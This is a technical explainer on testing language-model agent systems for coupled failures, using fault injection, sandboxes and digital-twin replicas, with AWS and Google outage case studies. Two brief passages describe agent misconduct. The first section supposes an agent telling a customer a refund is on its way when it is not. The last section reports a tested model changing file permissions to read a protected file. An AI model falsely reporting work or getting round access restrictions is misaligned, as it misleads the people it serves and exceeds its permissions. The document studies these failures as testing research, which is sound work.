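# Testing agent systems for rare coupled failures with digital twins, sandboxes and fault injection

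## Agent systems, coupled failures and the tools for testing them

An agent system is software in which one or more language models use other programs, called tools, to look up records, send messages, change settings or move money. Such a system depends on many services, and some of its worst failures occur only when two or more things go wrong together, for example when a payment service slows down while a permission check is returning out-of-date answers. These combinations are rare in operation, and provoking them in a live business would harm its customers. Testers therefore build a replica of the services around the agents, isolate it from the real world and deliberately cause the faults there. Most of their vocabulary is older than language models and comes from fault-tolerant computing and the engineers who run large websites.

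### One refund request

The example throughout is an imaginary retailer with a fleet of support agents that answer customers and issue refunds. The agents rely on an orders database, a model service that runs the language model, a payment service that sends the money, and a policy service that approves or rejects the agents' proposed actions. The payment service normally receives 100 requests a second and can handle 150.

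Suppose a customer writes that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back. An ordinary program, the agent loop, receives the message and looks in the agent's memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations. It finds a note that this customer has never had a refund. The loop sends the note, the message and a list of tools to the model service. A tool is a function that the loop can run when the model's output contains a request for it. Here the output is a short structured request to look up an order number. The loop queries the orders database, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model service.

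The next output is a request for a $180 refund. Before contacting the payment service, the loop checks the request with the policy service, whose rules let an agent refund up to $100 alone and require a review above that. The loop therefore sends a message with the order and the complaint to a reviewing agent, which has its own loop and makes its own call to the model service. After the reviewer approves, the policy service allows the refund, and the payment service pays it and returns a confirmation. One more call to the model service produces the reply to the customer, and the loop then writes a line to memory.

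That refund took four calls to the model service, two to the policy service and one each to the orders database and the payment service, plus messages between the two agents and the use of memory. Any of these steps can be slow, fail outright or return something wrong. In a conventional program, the programmer decides in advance what happens after a timeout, but in an agent system that depends partly on the model, which receives the error as text. Its next output may repeat the call, try a different tool or tell the customer that the money is on its way. To find out which happened, a tester reads the trace, which records the sequence of model calls, tool calls, messages and timings from one run.

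### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people mix up in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

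A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or condition activates it, and many errors never affect the system's external behavior. Suppose the refund tool always labels amounts as dollars. The fault has no effect while every order is in dollars. When the first order in euros arrives, the loop holds an amount with the wrong currency, which is an error. If the payment service rejects the mismatch, the customer gets the right sum a little later, but if it pays, the customer gets the wrong sum and the system has failed.

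Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 followed the same course in a real policy-checking component, Service Control. Google's incident report, copied to the status page of the software company Ventrata, traces the outage to code that lacked proper error handling. A policy change with unintended blank fields entered the system's databases that day, and Google's replication spread it worldwide within seconds. The blank fields caused the code to follow a null pointer, a reference to data that does not exist. The programs then went into a crash loop, according to Google's statement in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. The missing error handling was the dormant fault and the blank fields activated it, so Service Control would have kept running with either one alone.

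How the three terms apply depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The crash was a failure of Service Control, but an external fault for every service that relied on it. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it and may or may not cause that system to fail.

### Three kinds of coupling

A coupled failure needs two or more faults or components to interact; two faults occurring at the same time are not enough. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair broken cloud systems, injects two faults into a social-network application. A wrong network port makes users' requests fail, and a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring service from starting. Users would see the same failure without the scheduling mistake, so the two faults do not interact to cause it.

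Components may fail together because of a shared cause. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety-filtering service used by all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform. The filter lost capacity, and customers received overload errors from Gemini versions 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for an hour and 58 minutes, according to the incident report reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). If a retailer had planned to switch from one Gemini model to another in an emergency, the backup would have failed for the same reason.

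Shared causes also make simple risk calculations unreliable. If two services fail independently and each is down for one hour in every thousand, both are down together for about one hour in a million. If a shared component causes all of their downtime, they are down together for one hour in a thousand.

In a chain of effects, one component's failure sets off the next. In *Chaos Engineering*, Netflix engineers Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe two such chains from their own systems. In the first, an overloaded server answered more and more slowly while a client program put its outgoing requests in a queue with no size limit. The queue grew until the client ran out of memory and failed too. In the second, a service returned a momentary error, and a cache stored it as a valid answer and served it to other clients. The same could happen at the retailer if the orders database failed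 for a second and a cache kept the reply "no such order". Agents would then go on refusing a legitimate refund long after the database had recovered.

In a feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. Suppose the payment service slows down for a few seconds. Requests time out, and the agents send them again. If each refund now takes two attempts, 200 requests a second reach a service that can handle 150. The service stays slow, more requests time out, and the agents keep retrying even though the original disturbance is over. This is a retry storm, a form of metastable failure, which is a degraded state that sustains itself after its trigger has ended.

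*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon employees, describes metastable failures as a rare class that remains even though existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. A tester can still produce one on demand. Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application's internal calls to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They sent the application 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloaded the processors, which was enough to start a retry storm.

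One incident can involve all three kinds of coupling. A shared safety filter fails, requests pile up in the agents' queues, and the agents' retries keep the filter overloaded after engineers have restored its configuration.

### Sandboxes, digital twins and fault injection

A sandbox is an isolated, instrumented environment in which actions have no effect on real systems. In the retailer's sandbox, the refund tool connects to a stand-in for the payment service that records each transfer but sends no money, and no e-mail can reach a real customer. In computer security, the word originally referred to isolation. For tests of AI systems, *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) also requires ways to monitor the run, intervene in it and preserve the evidence, but its definition allows supervised trials in the real world as well.

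"Digital twin" has a strict and a loose sense. The strict sense comes from engineering, where the term emerged around 2010 during planning work at NASA. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual representation that mimics a particular system, continually receives data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions about it. Information has to flow both ways. For example, the twin of an aircraft engine receives new data after flights, and engineers use its predictions to maintain that same engine. Several experts also told the National Academies committee that the term has no agreed definition.

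Software developers often use "digital twin" to mean any faithful clone. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* is a set of clones of outside services, including Slack, the issue tracker Jira and the login service Okta. Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration, reports that the company was using them while it built software to manage user permissions across such services. StrongDM builds each clone from the service's published interface and from odd cases its developers have observed, then compares the clone with the original until it finds no more differences. It can then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service. This procedure doesn't update the clone continuously, so a change to the real Slack can leave the clone out of date until somebody compares them again.

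For agent systems, the loose sense of "digital twin" is the useful one, provided that it still includes comparison with the real system. Here, a digital twin is a replica of a particular system or service, built from the real one and checked against it. A twin must also be isolated to serve as a sandbox. An excellent replica of the payment service is dangerous if its confirmation e-mails still go to real customers. A sealed environment whose imitation payment service always returns "paid" is a safe sandbox, but the imitation is a poor twin because it lacks fidelity, which means a close match to the real system's behaviour in the respects that a test depends on. To test for a retry storm, the twin needs the correct limit of 150 requests a second, while the wording on the receipt hardly matters.

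Fault injection means causing a chosen fault at a chosen point and time to observe the response. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes a typical set-up as a target system, a generator that gives it work to do, an injector that causes the faults and a monitor that records what follows. The paper also warns that fault injection can show what a system does once a fault is present but cannot measure the mean time between failures, because the tester decides how often the fault occurs.

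### From circuit boards to agents

Engineers began injecting faults in the 1970s by short-circuiting connections on circuit boards. By the time of the 1997 survey, they were forcing false signals onto chips' pins and bombarding chips with heavy ions. FIST, a Swedish system, put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to radiation and compared its behaviour with the other's. Radiation imitates a natural cause of faults, but the experimenter cannot choose exactly when or where an ion strikes. Software offered more control at less cost. Ferrari, a tool from the University of Texas, interrupted a running program at a set instruction or time and changed the contents of memory or the processor's registers.

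Netflix applied the idea in a working business. *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (2010), a blog post, quotes the company's John Ciancutti on Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down parts of Netflix's service at random. Netflix (2011) later announced a "Simian Army" of tools, some of which it had yet to build. Latency Monkey delayed traffic between services. A long enough delay made a service appear dead to one chosen client while everyone else could still use it. Chaos Gorilla simulated the loss of an entire Amazon availability zone. Netflix compared the practice to a driver puncturing a tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to make sure they could change one on a motorway at night.

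Basiri and colleagues later defined this practice, chaos engineering, as experimentation on a distributed system (one spread over many computers) to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in operation. The experimenter picks a measure of normal service, predicts that it will hold steady, introduces a realistic disturbance for one group of users and compares them with a control group. Netflix's measure was the number of videos users start each second. For example, to check that users can do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching, an engineer makes all requests to it fail for a small share of users and looks for a difference in video starts.

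The Netflix engineers insist on running such experiments on the live production system. They argue that no test copy reproduces everything and that artificial clients never behave quite like real ones. Yet even Netflix only simulated the loss of an Amazon region, by redirecting traffic, because it had no power to switch one off. There is more reason for caution with agents that move money, because a retailer may never recover a refund paid to the wrong person, whereas a viewer whose film does not start can press the button again. Testing in a sandbox avoids that harm, but the tester then has to deal with all the differences between the copy and the original that the Netflix engineers warned about.

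Researchers began applying fault injection to language-model agents only recently. In January 2026, *ReliabilityBench* presented what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic application of chaos engineering to evaluating such agents. Other tools followed within months. AgentChaos, by Gou Tan and colleagues, alters the responses the model service returns. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages between agents, and argues for injecting them because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and that records matching traces of the disturbed and undisturbed runs. In the refund example, it could corrupt the order lookup or delay the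 reviewer's approval. Its developers were still working on support for memory faults, such as a false note about the customer's earlier refunds.

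## Why operating records rarely show or reproduce coupled failures

A retailer that runs agents already has traces, error logs and incident reports. These records are a poor source for learning about coupled failures, although using them would cost far less than building a replica and breaking it. Most coupled failures have not yet happened when a tester looks for them, and the rest are hard to reproduce.

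### How often two faults coincide

Suppose the payment service is slow in 0.1% of hours and the policy service gives out-of-date answers in 0.1% of hours, or just under nine hours a year each. If the faults are independent, they coincide in one hour in a million (0.001 × 0.001), or about one hour every 114 years.

Shared causes make that figure too hopeful, and reliability engineers allow for them with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's faults comes from a cause that strikes every component in the group at once. The formula in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), amounts to this:

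Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Q is the total probability that a component has failed. The first term covers faults that affect only that component, and the second covers faults it shares with others.

If β = 5%, a value chosen only for illustration, one fault in twenty comes from the shared cause. That cause disables both services in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of hours, and their separate faults coincide in another (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000009. Both services therefore fail together in 0.0000509 of hours, which is about one hour in 19,600, or once in 2.2 years. This is about fifty times as often as if all their faults were independent.

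The retailer cannot determine β from records that contain no coincident faults. Its logs of single faults show that Q is 0.001, but the two terms add up to Q whatever β is, so those logs fit every value of β equally well. If β is 5%, the retailer should expect 0.45 coincident hours a year, and the chance of a year with none is e^(−0.45), or 64%, compared with 99% if β is 0. A year without coincident faults is therefore likely in both cases, and at the usual 95% confidence it rules out only values of β above about a third.

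Even this estimate overstates how often overlaps would appear in the records, because it treats each hour as independent, while real faults persist from one hour to the next. If each service has one nine-hour disturbance a year, β = 5% means that one disturbance in twenty is shared. The retailer would then wait twenty years on average for the first shared disturbance, which would last nine hours. Some overlaps also cause no failure. A slow payment service may do no harm at four in the morning, when few requests reach it.

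The nuclear industry makes up for scarce data by pooling it. According to the NRC, its database holds 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, roughly ten a year across the US industry, and analysts use these pooled records to estimate how often faults are shared. Most of their estimates concern duplicate parts within one system, such as two pumps doing the same job. The NRC's standard plant models leave out shared causes that affect similar parts in different systems, largely because of how analysts code the failure data, and the NRC acknowledges that this omission understates risk. The retailer's problem falls into this omitted category because its payment service and policy service are different systems, and it has only a few years of its own logs. It can still use the beta-factor model to ask "what if 5% of faults were shared?", which is close to the NRC's recommendation to use the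 model when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough.

### Why a recorded failure is hard to replay

Suppose the overlap has happened. A customer received two refunds for one coffee machine, and the retailer has the trace. An engineer wants to rerun the incident with a shorter timeout to see whether the second refund disappears.

A trace leaves out much of what produced the incident. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected traces with Langfuse, a tool for recording agent runs. Each entry, or span, contains an identifier, the kind of step, its status, start time and duration, and a filtered copy of its input and output. The engineer can see from such a trace that the payment call took 31 seconds, but not whether four requests or four thousand were waiting ahead of it. The trace also omits the contents of the cache and the version of the refund rules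 that each copy of the policy service had loaded. Even the order of events can be uncertain, because each machine timestamps entries by its own clock, and a difference of a few milliseconds between clocks can reverse the recorded order of two steps.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) sets a stricter standard for recording. To replay a run from a given step, an engineer needs the exact state from which the agent decided (including its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history) and a record of every other input that could vary. The engineer can then feed the model's recorded outputs back in, and the ordinary code around the model will repeat what it did. To learn what a shorter timeout would have changed, however, the engineer has to let the model respond again, and its new response may differ for reasons unrelated to the timeout.

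One reason is the randomness deliberately built into how language models generate text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Most providers set it to 1.0 by default, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used that value to measure agents as businesses run them. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

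In practice, the same request to a model can produce different text because of other people's traffic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains the mechanism. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. A model server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. A busier server therefore gives slightly different probabilities for the same request. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

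Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Fixing the random seed would not have prevented this, because a seed controls only the random draw, not the arithmetic before it, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

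Operators who run their own models can prevent this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the change increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used model server. A retailer that rents its model from a provider cannot control how the provider's servers do the arithmetic.

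It is less clear how much this affects an agent's actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, repeated each of twelve temperature-zero calls 20 times. With no other traffic on the server, each call gave the same answer every time. With other traffic, four of the twelve calls gave varying answers, but the differences were only in wording and no medical order changed. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they used DeepSeek-v4-pro, a commercially hosted model, to diagnose faults from traces. A second run at temperature zero changed 48% of its first-choice diagnoses, although overall accuracy moved by less than a point. Average accuracy can therefore be stable even when replaying a single case gives a different result. Replay is harder still when a coupled failure involved overload at the model service, because the original batches were unusual and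 a quiet server will not recreate them.

A recording stops being usable once the replayed agent acts differently from the original. For example, in the original run, the agent's first refund request timed out, the agent repeated it, and the payment service returned "paid". In the replay, the agent instead checks the status of the first request. The recording has no response to that check, and returning the recorded "paid" would be wrong because the replayed agent never sent a second refund request. The engineer can either stop there or connect the agent to a replica of the payment service, which works out the correct response from the current state of the accounts.

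Shah's software takes the second approach, re-running the agent many times from a chosen step against simulated tools that return reproducible results. It does not cover real tools with side effects. Because hosted models' outputs vary, it also reports how often the replayed model chose the recorded action.

Repeated runs are also needed to divide a failure between two causes. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the model decides it afresh. Both went wrong in the recorded run. Redoing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 points. Those add up to 140, but redoing both steps lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%, because the second step redone takes it from 30% to 9%, a drop of 21. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing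 a joint result, averages 70 and 21 to give each step 45.5 points, which add up to 91. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points from simulated runs. A single trace, however detailed, covers only one of the four combinations of recorded and redone steps that this calculation needs.

### Which faults are visible in a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models can find faults by reading traces without replaying them. They used five applications, each with three to five cooperating agents. They ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, which produced 275 traces. They removed every mark of the injection and asked five models to name the fault.

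The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for guessing. It located the affected component in 31% and got both right in 22%. Success varied widely by kind of fault. The table shows how many of 25 traces had the right answer among a model's first three guesses. The bottom row counts the fault-free runs that the model correctly identified as fault-free.

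| Fault | What the injector did | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Returned an error in place of a result | 24 | 25 |
| Timeout between agents | Made a delegated task exceed its time limit | 23 | 20 |
| Slow tool | Delayed a response by about 15 seconds | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong agent | Sent a task to an agent other than the intended one | 10 | 3 |
| Slow reply between agents | Delayed a reply by about 15 seconds | 7 | 13 |
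| Corrupted output | Altered the content of a tool's response | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong tool | Redirected a call to a different tool | 3 | 5 |
| Loop | Made the agent repeat the same call | 2 | 6 |
| Guardrail bypass | Let through a request that the rules forbid | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | Added an oversized response to the model's input | 0 | 1 |
| No fault | Nothing | 22 | 24 |

The models found faults that leave an error message and missed most of the others, for different reasons. A loop is visible in a trace as at least three identical calls, so a simple counting rule would probably catch it. Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work, so the low score for loops is due more to the language models they tried than to any gap in the record.

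A bypassed guardrail is harder to identify from a trace. In the retailer's system, for example, the policy service might approve a $180 refund without the required review. The trace would show an ordinary approval, and nobody could tell it was wrong without knowing the rule and the facts it should have applied to. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison did not help with this fault. It did help with faults that involved abnormal size or speed, raising Qwen3-14B's score by 55 percentage points for context overflow and by 35 for slow tools.

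Ordinary variation can also hide a fault. The injected 15-second delay was obvious on a short tool call. But on a task handed to another agent, whose running time varies, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower. An operator would have the same trouble telling whether a reviewing agent was slow because of a fault or because the complaint was long.

Every faulty trace in this study contained one injected fault. Zhang and colleagues note that real deployments mix faults. Detecting a coupled failure means detecting that mix. The retailer's two refunds might show up as one timeout, which is easy to find, and one stale approval, which is nearly invisible. An operator who stops at the timeout will leave the stale approval unfixed.

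### Known bugs that would not reproduce

Developers often cannot reproduce a bug even when they have a written bug report, the source code and the eventual fix, which leaves them much better placed than an operator with only a trace. *AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of AI agents built to reproduce bugs automatically in open-source agent software. It covers bugs in the harness, the code around the language model that handles its tools, memory and workflow.

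The system first builds a container, a packaged environment with the right versions of everything the program needs. It then writes a test that must fail on the faulty version of the code in the way the report describes and pass on the repaired version. The test may replace the model and the network with imitations, but it must run the real faulty code.

The best of three underlying models reproduced 63 of 225 bugs, or 28%. Together, the three models reproduced 75, of which human reviewers judged 74 to be genuine. The environment alone caused 128 of the best model's 162 failures, for example when software packages would not install. The test caused another 21, and the two together caused 13. Most of the failures had little to do with randomness.

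One of the harder cases was a report that AgentScope, a framework for building agents, crashed an agent after losing its connection to a companion program, Studio. Rewriting the test 25 times did not reproduce the crash. In the last attempt, the container was still loading an installed copy of the package instead of the code under test, and the test was checking for the wrong behaviour. The system reproduced the bug only after changing the container and the test together.

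These figures probably overstate how hard the task is now, because Cheng and colleagues chose inexpensive models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 to process many reports. Better models should install packages more reliably. But each of these bugs was in a single program with public code, while the retailer's double refund depends on several services, at least one of which belongs to another company.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

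Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, had a large coupled failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives an unusually full account of it. The failure began in the automation that maintains the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. DNS translates a service's name into the addresses of its machines.

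A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, two Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked its plan and began work, but met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
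2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of them and applied it quickly everywhere.
3. B then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. At the same time, A finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A's check was by now long out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted A's plan, which was the one in use.

DynamoDB's regional address no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion had also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The failure required both the delay and the clean-up. The flaw is a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish.

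DynamoDB was unreachable from 11:48 p.m., and engineers had restored its DNS records by 2:25 a.m. By then the outage had disrupted a second system, the DropletWorkflow Manager, which manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region during the outage. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but servers without a lease could not accept new ones.

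When the database returned, the manager tried to re-establish the leases, but there were so many that the work timed out. Each timeout added more work to the queue, and the manager stopped making progress. This overload sustained itself after the original fault was over, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Backlogs in network configuration and faulty health checks on load balancers caused further problems until the afternoon.

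Ordinary logs would have recorded the factors behind the race separately: how long Enactors took, how often they had to retry, how old a plan was when it took effect, and when clean-ups ran. An engineer who already suspected the combination could have compared the longest recorded delay with the age at which the clean-up deletes a plan. But AWS described the delay on 19 October as unusually high, so the two figures may never have been close in earlier logs. It would have been easier to delay one Enactor in a test and let the other overtake it.

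The lease problem looks more predictable, since it is largely arithmetic, but a calculation based on records from quiet days would have underestimated the total time needed. That total is the number of servers multiplied by the time one lease takes, adjusted for how many the manager can handle at once, and it is then compared with the timeout. AWS reports that emptying the queues shortened processing times, which implies that a long queue had lengthened them.

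DynamoDB had an earlier disruption in the same part of the country on 20 September 2015. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that DynamoDB divides its tables into partitions spread over many storage servers, and that each server has to learn from a central service which partitions it holds. AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015) reports that a brief network disruption left that central service overloaded, and that customers such as Netflix and Airbnb had problems for six to eight hours. In both 2015 and 2025, a short interruption led to overload in a service that a whole fleet of servers depended on. A tester who had read the 2015 report would have had good reason to ask what happens when every lease runs out at once, but could not have found the answer there, because the lease manager is a different system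 with its own limits. After the 2025 outage, AWS said that it was building tests of the manager's recovery, in addition to its existing large-scale tests.

### What records are good for

Incident reports are a good source of fault types, including ones a tester would not think of. During the October outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate customers. The site was designed to bypass an account-information service if that service failed to respond. The service instead responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it. The equivalent test at the retailer is to have a policy service promptly return a wrong answer, which is a separate test from having it return no answer. AWS publishes summaries of its major incidents and keeps them up for at least five years, so a tester can collect such cases without having experienced them.

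The retailer's traces also show how long a payment normally takes, how much longer the slowest calls take than the typical one, and how much time passes between a policy decision and the refund it permits. Testers can use these timings to decide how long an injected delay should be. A 15-second delay is a severe fault for an order lookup but may fall within the normal variation in a reviewing agent's response time. The spread of timings matters more than the average, because the AWS race required one Enactor to be much slower than usual while another ran at full speed.

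Incident histories mislead testers who use them to estimate how likely a fault is. They contain only what happened and was noticed, under the software and traffic of the time. Selection and small samples can also distort the estimates, as they did in a study of an agent that repairs clusters of computers. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether showing the agent reports of past incidents improved its work. An apparent gain of 19% was an artefact of selection, and small samples exaggerated effects about threefold. In a controlled comparison, the pooled gain was 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

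Finally, a recorded failure can become a permanent test if the tester doesn't try to repeat it word for word. For the double refund, the test would keep the customer's message, the state of the order and the account, the slow payment and the stale approval. It would let the model respond freely, then check the accounts to confirm that the customer received $180 only once. Since the model's behaviour varies, a single pass proves little, and the tester should run the case many times. Under a looser form of the rule that Cheng and colleagues applied, the old version of the system should fail the test at least some of the time, because a test that it always passes has not reproduced the incident.

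## Building the digital twin and isolating the sandbox

Developers often test against a mock, a small program that stands in for a real service and returns prepared answers. For example, a mock payment service might always return "paid". That is enough to check that an agent can issue a refund. But the mock has no queue to overflow, so it answers every request immediately, even if the agents send 200 a second. It also keeps no accounts, so a tester cannot tell whether a customer received $180 or $360.

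### What the replica must reproduce

For coupled failures, five properties of the real system matter most: its interface, its state, its timing, its capacity and its shared dependencies.

The interface matters because the wording of a reply can change an agent's next step. An agent that receives "Request timed out" is likely to try again, while one that receives "Request timed out, refund may have been processed" is likely to check the status first. If the replica returns the wrong message, the test will show retries that wouldn't happen with the real service, or miss retries that would.

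The replica must keep its state between calls. After it pays a $180 refund, its accounts must show the payment even if the confirmation never reached the agent. An agent that gets no confirmation may retry and issue the refund twice, and a mock without accounts cannot reproduce that failure.

Timing includes timeouts, the lifetime of cached data and the expiry of approvals. The test can produce a stale approval only if the replica of the policy service keeps a copy of the rules for a while, say five minutes, after the original changes. Testers can save time by moving the replica's clock forward, but the language model still takes a few real seconds to answer. If only some of the clocks run fast, events that race each other in the real system may finish in a different order in the test.

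Each simulated service needs a capacity limit and a queue. If 200 requests a second arrive at a payment service that can handle 150, the queue grows by 50 a second. After 30 seconds it holds 1,500 requests, and a new one has to wait ten seconds (1,500 ÷ 150). If the agents give up after ten seconds, requests that arrive after this point start to time out. A mock that always answers in three seconds would never produce these timeouts.

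The digital twin must keep shared dependencies shared. Suppose the payment and policy services both check passwords with the same login service. If the twin gives each of them its own copy, a shared cause of failure becomes two independent faults. In the beta-factor model, this sets β to zero for that cause, whatever its value in the real system.

### Clones of outside services

The retailer cannot run another company's payment service on its own machines, so it has to build an imitation from the outside. StrongDM's clones, which also cover three Google products, are the best-known recent example. StrongDM says that building a faithful clone of a large commercial service was always possible but never worth the expense, and that it became worthwhile within months.

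Coding agents made it practical to build the clones. As Willison (2026) understood the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, StrongDM's team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's interface and had it write a clone as a single self-contained program. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the team used popular client libraries as compatibility targets. A client library is ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with a service. If Slack's library works unchanged with the clone, the clone handles at least the requests and replies that the library uses.

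All of this is StrongDM's own account, which gives no error rate for the clones. The company values its clones partly because they have no rate limits, but a test for coupled failures needs to reproduce the real service's rate limit, so the tester would have to put it back.

ClawsBench, a benchmark for office agents, offers more detailed evidence about what goes wrong in such clones. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built mocks of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, each with its own database. They checked every mock in the same way:

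1. They recorded requests and replies from a real account, 169 pairs in all.
2. They compared the mock's replies with the recorded ones at every level of detail, including the names of fields, the types of values, the form of an empty list and the side effects of each change.
3. They wrote 328 automated tests to keep the mock's replies in the same form as the real ones.
4. They tracked which parts of each interface the mock, the recordings and the tests covered.

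Li and colleagues found 11 recurring classes of bug through the comparison and fixed them all before testing any agents. In the most frequent class, a mock returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. In the second most frequent, the mock listed a field as empty, while the real service omitted it. Li and colleagues also recorded 65 surprising behaviors of the real services.

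Most of the 11 classes concern the form of a reply, but two would distort a test of coupled failures. Some mocks applied the wrong side effects after a change, and some stored a fixed value where the real service calculates one. If a clone of the payment service had the second bug, the field for the amount still refundable would stay at $180 after the first refund. An agent that checked this field before retrying would then issue the refund again, and the tester would report a coupled failure that exists only in the clone.

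A comparison can also fail merely because the clone lacks the customer or file that a recorded request refers to. *MCP-Persona* (2026) deals with this by inferring the real service's state before each recorded call and loading that state into the simulator. It checked 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Including failures makes sense for fault injection, because tests with injected faults produce error replies far more often than ordinary use does.

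Even a well-checked clone can lack the properties that coupled failures depend on. The ClawsBench mocks omit rate limits, delays and simultaneous access, and each runs separately and shares no state with the others. So the mocks cannot become overloaded, and a fault in one can reach another only through the agent.

It is easier to give simulated systems shared data than shared faults. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates a fictional company from a single random seed and presents it through simulators of 66 business products. The same customer appears in both the sales and support systems, and the same seed always produces the same company. The simulators are read-only, which protects the answer key but rules out any failure in which an agent performs an action twice or acts on something another agent has just changed.

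### Real software under controlled faults

A tester who can run the actual software has less to imitate. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes RetryRealistic, which gives agents eight tools that work on real files, real databases, a local web server and a command line limited to 24 commands. The web server's replies are prepared in advance, so this part is still a mock.

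For each run, the software creates a new temporary folder and fills it with the files, databases and web pages that the task needs. The tester chooses one of nine fault types and a target tool, and can also specify text that the request must contain. The first matching call triggers the fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on a retry half the time, while the other six types persist. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a planned way around the fault.

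Three of the nine faults can come from the real components. The operating system refuses to open a protected file, and the web server returns "service unavailable" or "not authorised". For the other six, an injector between the agent and the tool returns the error that the real component would give, such as "database is locked". A real operating system also lets the agent respond in ways that the designer of a mock might not have thought of. For example, the agent can change the permissions on a protected file and then read it. One of the four models tested did this with considerable success once Kaynar and colleagues allowed it.

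RetryRealistic was not designed to study overload and could not do so unmodified, because its rule for retries does not account for load. If a fault has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, the chance that it survives three retries is 0.5³, or 12.5%, whether there is one agent or ten thousand. In an overloaded service, each extra retry lowers everyone's chance of success. The locked-database error likewise comes from the injector, whereas a real database locks when two programs try to write at once.

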